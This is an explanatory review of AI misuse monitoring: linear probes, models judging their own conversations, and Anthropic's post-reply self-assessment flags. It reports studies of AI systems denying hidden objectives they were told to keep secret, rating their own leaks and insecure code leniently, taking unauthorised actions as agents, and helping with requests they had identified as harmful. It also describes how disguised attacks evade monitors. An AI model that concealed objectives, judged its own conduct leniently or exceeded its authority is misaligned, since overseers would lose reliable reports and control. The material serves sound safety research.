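Instructing Llama and Gemma to classify helped the probe almost as much with the meaningless labels A and B as with "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that most of the gain comes from the act of classifying. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

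The labels made a large difference, however, at the strict thresholds that a live system needs. With false alarms held to 1%, naming the real classes raised recall on Llama by an average of 20 points, while the meaningless labels A and B lowered it by 8. On HarmBench, recall was 24% with no instruction, 45% with the real classes and 4.5% with A and B. David and Fomin treat the exact sizes with caution because recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, but real labels beat meaningless ones on all nine collections for both Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, recall rose by about 4 points with either set of labels.

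David and Fomin argue that the result with A and B answers half of Wang and colleagues' objection, since the gain cannot come from attack vocabulary if the instruction contains none. This holds for the gain, but the user's message still contains alarming words, and the experiment does not prevent the probe from relying on them. The other half of the objection concerns the form of instructions, and here David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm. Their benchmarks also include no set of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as XSTest.

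The method improves the probe with few resources, and the improvement carries over to datasets not used in training, which addresses the first shortcoming Wang and colleagues found. It does not show whether the improved probe would still flag a harmless request, such as one for bread.

### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

Comparing a probe with a word-based classifier, on texts whose words alone don't reveal whether they are harmful, can show whether the probe detects more than vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026) made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using XSTest, which matches safe requests with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of request left out of its training. Probes on four models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier, so they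 were using more than the words.

Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a collection by different authors that also contains harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. The Llama probe scored lowest of the probes, only 0.03 above the classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these harmless requests but at most 3% of everyday instructions.

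Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. For each probe, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, but these thresholds caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold, so some of their probes may still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with all the scores shifted too low. A company could correct such a shift with a few labelled examples from its own traffic, but it could not fix a bad ranking that way.

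Tsatsos also found that probes trained on a base model kept almost the same AUROC on two models derived from it by further training, so a new model does not always need a new probe.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a harder test that uses pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be for help analysing a malicious program after an attack on the user's employer, and the other for help adapting the program for use. Schwarz trained probes on five models with AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes separated new AdvBench requests from the safe requests in XSTest with an AUROC above 0.99, but on 70 matched pairs their AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.86.

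The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83 to 93% of pairs. But a legitimate request about malware could still score above a harmful request about something else, so no single threshold worked well. At the thresholds Schwarz had set in advance, the probes flagged 94 to 100% of the harmful requests and 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones, so in effect they detected dangerous subjects. A system that used the same score to block requests would block most of the legitimate ones from security staff and researchers.

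The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, the best-known test for false alarms. A probe can therefore pass XSTest and still wrongly flag legitimate work in a sensitive field, because a question about analysing malware has the same subject as a dangerous request, whereas one about killing a Python process only has a word in common with it.

Word-based classifiers trained on the same data as Schwarz's probes did little better than chance on the pairs, scoring 0.54 to 0.57, so the activations contributed something. Training on matched pairs raised the scores of the probes on three of the models to at least 0.98 on unseen pairs, but a word-based classifier with the same training reached 0.955. The wording of the pairs evidently contained clues to the right answer, so high scores after such training are weaker evidence than they seem that the models recognize harm.

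Training a probe on matched harmless examples still helps a company that only wants fewer false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of conversations that matched an attack but contained no injection. A probe trained with matched harmless examples flagged 17% of such conversations in applications it had seen during training.

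### Long inputs, long conversations and disguise

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini also had to distinguish requests to attack a computer system from requests to defend one, which read much alike. Their training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In testing, the probe they selected flagged 6.7% of such questions and missed 8.6% of short attacks. A probe that reacted only to the subject of cybersecurity could not have separated the two this well. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with other probes and with language models, but not with a word-based classifier, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the activations.

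Prompt length was a harder problem. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These long prompts were mostly computer code, with a harmful request placed at the start, at the end or near the end.

In a mean probe, a harmful request of 50 tokens contributes less than 0.01% of the average over a prompt of 900,000 tokens. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1. If each token in the request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (a difference of 5 in *q*·*a*), the request has 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000.

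Kramár and colleagues call their maximum-based probe MultiMax. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a shorter list, *y*ⱼ. The probe then has several sets of weights, *v*₁ to *v*_H, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token:

score = maxⱼ(*v*₁·*y*ⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(*v*_H·*y*ⱼ).

Harmless code can't dilute a maximum score, but it adds more tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time.

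The probe they selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. With *s*ⱼ for the score of token *j* and αⱼ for its attention weight, the average for the window that ends at token *t* is

(αₜ₋₉*s*ₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ*s*ₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ).

Text outside the window has no effect on this average, and a single stray token has to outweigh its neighbours.

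| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 31% | 45% |
| Selected probe (windows) | 1.2% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13% | 21% | 34% |

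Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe tends to raise false alarms on long inputs, but in these results it raised none and missed most of the attacks. Training it on long prompts also solved the problem, reducing missed long attacks to 1.3%, but at 22 times the training cost. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at maximum-based ones by itself.

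The failure on long prompts was largely arithmetic, and a better formula fixed it. The multi-turn attacks instead test whether a monitor can follow a conversation that begins innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks and flagged 11% of harmless conversations on similar subjects. This may be partly because the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

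The red-team attacks were requests that a language model had disguised and that still drew harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42% of them, only slightly fewer than the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. One variant of MultiMax missed only 4% of the attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. A probe that misses disguised attacks can still be useful where a prompted classifier checks the doubtful cases.

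### Four tests for a probe

A developer who wants to treat a probe's score as recognition should first run it through these tests, with the threshold fixed in advance.

1. Held-out sources. Leave out a whole collection, together with any that closely resemble it, and report recall for each one separately. An average would have hidden the difference between 91% on AdvBench and 43% on HarmBench.

2. Harmless texts that sound dangerous. Use requests that share alarming words with harmful ones, as in XSTest, and also legitimate requests on the same subject as harmful ones, since Schwarz's probes passed the first kind and failed the second.

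3. Harmful texts that sound harmless. Reword harmful requests in ordinary language, confirm that the harm is still there, and add conversations in which it emerges only gradually. A probe that does well on the first two tests may still fail here, because it can avoid false alarms simply by waiting for explicit wording.

4. A word-count baseline. Train a simple text classifier on exactly the same examples as the probe, including any matched pairs, and run it on every other test. Only the probe's lead over this classifier is evidence that the activations add something to the words.

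## Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A developer can also ask the model to assess its own conversation. Wang and colleagues found that their models judged prompts well when asked, even where probes on the models' activations failed, so asking can elicit a judgement that a probe misses.

### Early versions of the question

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested a very simple version of this approach. They pasted a model's response into a fresh prompt and asked a second copy of the model to answer yes or no to whether the text contained harmful content. The second copy saw only the response, not the user's request. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each.

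Each model flagged 98% of its own harmful responses when the question came after the text. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own harmless responses, and Llama 2 flagged 9%. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless responses, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overcautious when it is told to look for harm before it reads anything.

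They conclude that the method reduces the success rate of attacks to almost zero, but 50 harmful responses are too few to show that. A filter that missed 5% of harmful responses would have about an 8% chance of catching all 50. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) tested a defence of this kind, Self-Examination, against seven types of attack. On average, 25% of attacks succeeded on one model and 7% on another. One type succeeded 86% of the time on the first model.

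Showing the judge only the response also removes context. An explanation of how much heart medicine is dangerous reads the same whether the request came from the worried daughter or from someone who had just mentioned wanting to poison a relative. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, compared showing the judging model the user's request, the response or both. Judging the request alone takes the least compute and can stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. Judging the response alone keeps the judge from seeing the user's text and any trick in it. Judging both gives the judge the most context but takes the most compute.

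Without a defence, attacks aimed at the answering model succeeded up to 95% of the time. Adding a defence cut the rate to nearly zero whichever text the judge checked, so these results gave little reason to prefer one option on accuracy. False alarms depended more on the judge. All four general models flagged at most 2% of 100 harmless requests. When the researchers added a meaningless string to each request, Llama-3 and GPT-4 still flagged none, but Vicuna, a small open model, flagged 91%.

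Companies have since moved to purpose-built monitors, such as the classifiers Anthropic runs alongside Claude, some of which are fine-tuned. But fine-tuning does not always help. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama-3 trained to detect unsafe text, did much worse on disguised attacks than the ordinary Llama-3. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* likewise reports relatively good results from general models with a basic prompt.

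A separate classifier has to read every conversation again, and a large one uses a lot of compute. According to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's self-assessment system, some classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's compute. Self-assessment avoids most of this extra computation. It returns to the older idea of asking the model itself, but does so in the original conversation instead of a fresh prompt.

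### What Claude writes after each reply

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the system adds an instruction like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" after each of Claude's replies. Claude answers with a short record that other software can read. For the daughter's question about the heart tablets, the record should contain only "not flagged". Claude fills in the full set of entries, including the kind of harm and a one-sentence explanation, only when it judges a request potentially harmful.

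Another Chinese report, APPSO's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), describes how Anthropic uses this self-assessment in its monitoring. It runs on every Claude model since Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, except for customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. Users see neither the instruction nor the verdict, and the system removes both before the next turn. Other classifiers still do the live blocking, and the verdict does not determine whether the reply goes out.

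新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) retells an example that Anthropic published. A user asks for a program that encrypts folders, supposedly for a company's security exercise, and then asks for more features until the program is ransomware. Claude complies throughout, but its assessment classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that Claude did not refuse, and assigns it the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refuses the request, and its assessment still flags the conversation, with a priority of 5.

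A monitor that counted refusals would have missed the first conversation, which is the more urgent one because the user got the program. In this example, at least, the model went along with a request but could recognise the harm one instruction later. That instruction let Claude judge the conversation as a whole instead of helping with the latest small step.

The instruction can also include permissions for a particular session. For example, it can state that a security team is authorised to look for vulnerabilities in certain software. AI寒武纪 reports that Claude then stopped flagging work on the permitted targets but continued to flag attacks on others. A probe can't take a new permission in plain words, so it would need retraining or a separate rule.

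### Why the verdict costs so little

When a language model processes a token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every word it writes. The cache is still there when Claude finishes its reply, so Claude can use it when processing the appended instruction.

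For a 10,000-token conversation, a separate classifier would have to process all 10,000 tokens plus its own policy instructions. With self-assessment, Claude reads an extra instruction of perhaps a dozen tokens and writes a verdict that averages about ten. The average is that low only because most verdicts are just "not flagged", since a sentence of explanation would take more than ten tokens. APPSO and 新智元 both put the extra compute at less than 2%.

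The saving requires the instruction to come after the conversation, because text inserted earlier would change the stored numbers for everything that follows it. Phute and colleagues also found fewer false alarms with this order. The saving also requires the judge to be the model that held the conversation, because a different model cannot use its stored numbers. A company that wanted an independent judge would have to process the conversation again with another model.

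### Training the assessor

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages, which the Chinese reports describe, rather than relying on a prompt alone. In the first, Claude learned to imitate the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which had Anthropic's detailed safety policies in its prompt. For each rule in the policies, the system generated pairs of requests, one that broke the rule and a harmless one that a monitor might mistake for a violation. 新智元 gives an example that pairs someone scanning a hospital's internal servers with a student who asks how vulnerabilities work while revising for an exam. Such pairs serve the same purpose as the matched examples that reduced false alarms in probes.

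Many of the training conversations show Claude complying with a harmful request. An assessor needs these examples, since a flag matters most when Claude has failed to refuse. They are also risky to train on, because a model normally learns to produce whatever text its training rewards, and Claude could have learned to comply. Anthropic therefore calculated the penalty only on the verdict. If the teacher's verdict has *m* tokens, and *p*ₖ is the probability that Claude gives to token *k* after reading the conversation and the verdict so far, the penalty is

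loss = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₘ).

The sum excludes the user's messages and Claude's replies. Claude reads them to predict the verdict, but training never rewards it for predicting them.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own verdicts and training reinforces those that earn a high score. AI寒武纪 lists six things that counted towards the score:

- whether the record had a valid format
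- whether Claude was right to flag the conversation or leave it unflagged
- whether it named the right category of harm
- whether it named the right subcategory
- whether it reported correctly that it had or had not refused
- how close its priority was to the teacher's.

The fifth item has a definite answer in the conversation itself. The others, except for the format, depend on how Anthropic's policies apply to the case, and the priority is openly judged against the teacher's opinion. AI寒武纪 concludes that Claude will also miss any kind of harm the teacher does not recognise.

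### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues report 78% recall for Claude Fable 5 at a false-positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, recall was 94%. 新智元 gives the cut-off for high priority as 7 out of 10 and says the test used a sample of real traffic, which makes it more informative than a test on invented conversations.

These percentages measure agreement between two models, because self-assessment is scored against the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 78% of the 800, or 624. The published figure is 78% whether self-assessment catches none or all of the other 200, but its true recall is 62% if it catches none and 82% if it catches all of them. The test would count those 200 correct flags as false alarms.

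Claude and the stronger classifier it is measured against probably share some blind spots. Claude learned its verdicts from a stronger Claude model with the policies in its prompt, and the classifier is also a stronger model with a prompt. If those two stronger models are similar, part of the 78% reflects only how well Claude learned to reproduce the verdicts it was trained on. The comparison also counts against self-assessment when the classifier flags a harmless conversation by mistake and Claude correctly does not.

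Human reviewers could correct for this by labelling a random sample of conversations that neither model flagged. If only one in 1,000 conversations is sensitive, they would have to read thousands to find a few misses. They could read fewer conversations by sampling from those that a third signal, such as a probe or a user's report, marks as suspicious, but they would then find only the misses that this signal catches.

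### Larger models and unfamiliar harms

Anthropic compared models of four sizes at a 1% false-positive rate. According to 新智元, the smallest caught about 16% of violations, the next two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% appear to come from separate tests, so the difference between them doesn't show an improvement.

A rise this steep supports the argument in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that spotting misuse is itself a capability. It also makes self-assessment a poor choice for small models, since a model with 16% recall misses about five in six violations. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had only modestly lower AUROC on smaller models, so probes seem to depend less on size, at least by that measure. Some of the rise may come from the labels. If a large model produced them, other large models may agree with it partly because they share its mistakes.

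Anthropic also tested whether Claude could flag harms that its assessment training had not covered. The team removed all examples of one type of harm, either cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data and then measured recall on that type. AI寒武纪 reports that recall hardly fell, and that for fraud it stayed between 80% and somewhat over 90%.

Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections. Claude probably did better because it had already learned about harms such as fraud in its general training, and the assessment training mainly taught it to report them in a fixed format. A probe has to learn what counts as harmful from its examples alone. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of harm, which would not have appeared in Claude's general training.

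### What the flags turned up

Anthropic does not treat a single verdict as proof. Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends organisations with several high-priority flags to the safety team. APPSO reports that, for cases that merit more attention, a separate classifier with the full policies reads the conversations and people then decide. Anthropic may close an account or report it to the authorities only after that.

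Grouping flags by customer makes the false alarms easier to manage, but ranking customers by their number of flags would not work. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags a day, so the top of the list would be mostly large customers. Counting only high-priority flags helps if harmless conversations rarely score 7 or more. Another remedy would be to divide each customer's count by their total number of conversations.

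Since June, Anthropic has used the flags to find large-scale misuse. According to AI寒武纪, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the flags led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

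Cases this large are weak evidence about recall, because a monitor that caught one violation in a hundred would still have raised 1,000 flags on a customer with 100,000 violations. They are better evidence of gaps in the other safeguards, which had apparently missed conduct on this scale. 新智元 reports that more than half of the offending organisations found through self-assessment had set off no other safeguard in the previous month. This is evidence that Claude's verdicts add information to Anthropic's existing monitors, and it does not depend on comparing those verdicts with the stronger classifier's.

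About a third of the flags fit none of Anthropic's existing categories. Some of these may be mistakes, but by grouping similar flags, staff found several recognisable problems, including prompt injections and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning in order to train other models. A probe trained on a fixed list of harms would have had no label for these problems. The flags also included cases where the user had done nothing wrong but Claude, working as an agent, had taken unauthorised actions.

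### Why the verdict blocks poorly

Since the verdict is ready a moment after the reply, Anthropic could use it to withhold harmful replies. The company tested this on 24 tasks in which attackers tried to get forbidden help. 新智元 and AI寒武纪 report that blocking replies based on the verdict lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. That is a drop from 19 successes to 13 in a small sample, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

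The explanation in both reports is that a block gives the attacker information. A user who sees a refusal knows which message caused it and can try another version. Self-assessment flagged 21 of the 24 attempts when it only recorded its verdicts.

Repeated attempts help the attacker if the monitor blocks what it catches, but they help the company if the monitor silently records it. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful attempts, independently of one another, and an attacker makes three. The chance that at least one gets past a blocking monitor is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance that a recording monitor catches at least one, which is all the company needs, is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. The same pattern holds for real attempts, although they are not independent, since attackers learn from each block and one blind spot may cover all three attempts.

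With silent recording, the attacker still gets the answer. That may be tolerable for a scam that needs weeks of work, because Anthropic can close the account before much of it is done. It doesn't help when a single answer could do great damage. The 21 flags measure the detection of attackers and the fall from 79% to 54% measures the prevention of harm, so they don't show that recording is better than blocking. A company needs some of each.

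### Judging a request and admitting a fault

In most conversations, self-assessment means asking Claude about the user's conduct. In related research, models report on their own conduct. Zhang and colleagues name several forerunners, including Self-Guard (2024), in which a model learns to check its own responses for harm, and work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2026) on training models to admit misconduct. However, a model that judges a request accurately may still be unwilling or unable to report its own fault.

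In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied whether a model would be willing to admit to a hidden objective. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task, such as planning a day trip, and a hidden objective, such as passing on the user's location, which they told it to keep secret. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model always denied it.

They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and, when asked, admitted it was false, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. Nothing in the training mentioned hidden objectives. Afterwards the model admitted to its hidden objective almost every time, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the conversations where it had none. The F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), rose from 0 to 0.98.

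The training changed what the model reported, but the model carried out the hidden objectives as often as before. The method is therefore useful for triggering oversight but does not correct the behavior. The objectives were also written in the model's instructions, so the result does not show that a model would report an aim it had acquired in training that was never explicitly stated.

Li and colleagues trained on the wrong answers as well as the admissions because they wanted the model to admit mistakes it would really make. Anthropic did not train on Claude's harmful replies, which it left out of the penalty. A few wrong answers about school subjects are acceptable in an experiment, but a company could not teach a public model to write ransomware so that the model could learn to report doing so.

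The wording of the question also affected what the model admitted. Asking about a hidden objective worked best, and asking whether its responses had been harmful worked worst. One possible reason is that some of the objectives, such as booking an overpriced flight, were not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". If so, a model instructed to reflect on the safety of a conversation could be similarly reluctant to report its own faults.

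Even when a model does report on itself, the report may be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models that had been further trained to behave in a particular way, such as giving harmful advice on one topic only. They added a small set of extra weights that makes such a model describe the behaviour in plain language. Their method detected all seven behaviours they tested, while the closest earlier method missed some and consistently reported behaviours the model did not have. Such reports suit an audit before release better than live monitoring, and an auditor would want to confirm each one by testing the model.

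Models judge their own recent actions leniently even when they have no secret to keep. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes and the forwarding of confidential emails. In one setup, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh prompt. In the other, the model rated the action right after taking it, either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question.

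When the model rated code changes in a fresh prompt, its ratings separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own change in a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it did so within the same reply. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect code, where a monitor is most needed. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that planted instructions had led them to write. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh prompt, and at 0 when it had just leaked them.

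The bias came from the action's position in the conversation as something the model had already done, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a fresh prompt. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues warn specifically against follow-up questions that reuse the cache, as self-assessment does. Their results do not carry over directly, because they tested models with ordinary prompts, whereas Anthropic trained Claude for this task on conversations in which it had complied. They also asked models to rate their own actions, while Anthropic mostly wants a judgement on the user's request. The leniency should matter little for the daughter's question or for a request that Claude refused. It could matter when Claude has complied, because calling the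 request harmful then means admitting that it helped with something harmful. It could matter most when Claude has exceeded its authority as an agent. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge the risk of leniency.

A company could measure the leniency on its own traffic by having the same model assess a sample of conversations twice, once within the original conversation and once in a fresh prompt, and counting how often the verdict changes. The model would need to have written the replies in the sample. In Khullar and colleagues' code tests, the bias largely disappeared when a model rated another model's work, so a lenient assessor could score nearly perfectly on another model's conversations.

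## How well recognition predicts what the model does

A model can judge a request correctly and still respond to it badly. Suppose an agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) runs an automatic pill dispenser for the father with the heart tablets. His daughter asks the agent to release the evening tablets as usual, but the dispenser's log shows two morning doses. The agent may or may not recognise the risk, and it may or may not release the tablets. A trigger that fires when the agent recognises the risk contributes something different in each of these four cases.

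| | The agent acts safely | The agent acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **It recognises the risk** | It notices the double dose, holds the tablets back and tells the family to ring a doctor. The trigger adds a second check, which this case may not need. | It notices the double dose and releases the tablets anyway. The trigger adds most here, because it can call in help that the agent did not. |
| **It misses the risk** | It never reads the log, but the dispenser has run out of tablets. The trigger stays silent and no harm follows. | It never reads the log and releases the tablets. The trigger stays silent and adds nothing. |

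Write *RS* and *RU* for the shares of risky cases in which the model recognises the risk and acts safely or unsafely, and *MS* and *MU* for the shares in which it misses the risk. Then

share of unsafe actions that the trigger can catch = *RU* / (*RU* + *MU*),

share of flags that come with an unsafe action = *RU* / (*RU* + *RS*).

If recognition always led to safe behaviour, *RU* would be zero and the trigger would never stop the model from doing harm. It could still help against users who try again after a refusal, which is one reason Anthropic's self-assessment also flags requests that Claude has refused. But for a trigger to prevent harmful actions, the model must often recognise the risk in the cases it gets wrong.

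### Can a model predict its own refusals?

Refusal is the easiest safe response to count. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from clearly safe questions to clearly harmful requests from AdvBench.

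Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then responded to the same request in a fresh context that did not include the prediction. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

A model that always predicted refusal would foresee every refusal and still be useless as a predictor. Gondil therefore used signal detection theory, which separates how well a predictor tells two outcomes apart from how far it leans towards one of them. The hit rate *H* is the share of refusals that the model had predicted. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly predicted a refusal. Sensitivity, *d*′, and bias, *c*, are

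*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion *x* of the curve below it. A *d*′ of 0 means that the predictions carry no information, and a negative *c* means that the model leans towards predicting refusal.

A model with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a *d*′ of about 2.9 and a *c* of −0.18, since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Its predictions distinguish well between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer, with a slight bias towards predicting refusal.

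| Model | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy near the boundary | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 78–79% | 98.3% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 75% | 96.4% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 66–69% | 89.8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 56–67% | 76.3% | 79% |

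Llama's sensitivity is as good as Claude's, but its accuracy is much worse because it predicts refusal too often. Only 69% of its predictions were right on requests it almost always answered, compared with 99% on requests it almost always refused.

All four models predicted their own refusals less accurately near the boundary, on requests they refused 20 to 40% or 60 to 80% of the time. This is mostly because they behave inconsistently on these requests. If a model refuses one of three wordings of a request, a forecaster who always guesses "answer" will be right two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that forecaster, and the Claude models did somewhat better. Gondil also attributes the drop to real uncertainty in the decision rather than to a failure of self-knowledge.

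Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was a good guide to whether its predictions were right. It gave top confidence to 85% of them, and 98.3% of those were right. The overall accuracy implies that it was right only about 80% of the time on the other 15%. If a system sent those 15% to a reviewer, the reviewer would see about two thirds of all the wrong predictions.

The same rule would make things worse with Llama. Its most confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall, so the less confident ones must have been right about 94% of the time. Sending only those to a reviewer would select the cases that least needed checking. GPT-5.2's confidence was little help either, since 80% of its errors came with its highest confidence rating. A developer has to check a model's confidence against its behaviour before using that confidence to route requests.

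The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline one part of a request and help with the rest, whereas Llama tends to either refuse or help with the whole request.

These figures don't measure safety, because a model that correctly predicts it will help with an attack is scored as a success. The errors are better evidence of the gap between recognition and action. They were most common on requests that Gondil had graded "likely harmful", which the models refused 57% of the time. In most of these errors, the model predicted that it would refuse but then answered. Gondil suggests that the models recognised these requests as harmful but had a higher threshold for refusing than they had predicted.

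A developer could use this mismatch by asking the model for both ratings and flagging any request that it rates as harmful but predicts it will answer. Gondil did not test this rule. The rule would miss requests that the model predicted it would refuse but then answered, so the developer would also need to check the actual response.

### Answering requests it has judged harmful

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* measured the gap more directly, using BELLS, a benchmark with 990 direct prompts, divided equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. In early 2025 the researchers compared how models classified the prompts with how they responded to them. They found that classification and response conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2.

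According to the results caption, these conflicts include prompts that a model called benign and then refused. The post's abstract describes them only as models answering questions that they had correctly identified as harmful, and the share of that kind may be well below 30 or 50%. Some of the conflicts may also be reasonable, since a model might class a borderline question about lock-picking as harmful and still give a careful answer that does no damage.

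Even a much smaller share would make a trigger useful. A system that first asked Mistral Large to classify each prompt, and held back the ones it labeled harmful, would stop answers that Mistral Large would otherwise have given. The models in these tests are old, and the gap between recognition and behavior may be narrower in current ones.

Models help with things they recognise as wrong much more often on some subjects than on others. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted the cases in which an open-weight model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying a harm and at least 3 out of 5 for giving guidance that would further it.

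| Subject | Identified the harm and gave guidance anyway |
|---|---|
| Trafficking | 4% |
| Corruption | 13% |
| Labour abuses | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 53% |
| Surveillance | 79% |

A trigger based on recognition would therefore prevent few harmful answers about trafficking, because models that recognise it almost never help. It could prevent many about surveillance, but a company may not want that. Employers and governments commission surveillance systems legally, and a request can comply with the company's policy even if the model thinks the system violates civil liberties. Because the trigger depends on what the model considers harmful, the reviewer who receives the flag has to judge the request by the company's standard.

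### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Early research on activations suggested that recognition and refusal were closely linked. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal. A direction is a list of weights like the one in a linear probe. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse, and removing it stopped them from refusing.

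Later work suggests that a probe can still detect harm when the model fails to refuse. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. It also reports that in models that handle images and text, directions that detected harmful combinations almost perfectly did not control refusal. If the same direction carried both signals, a probe on it would score high when the model was about to refuse and low when it was about to comply, so the trigger would not fire in the cases that most needed oversight.

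In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a related signal across models' written reasoning. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict whether the model would refuse, based on its activations at a text's last token. They then applied the probe to every token of the model's reasoning about harmful prompts.

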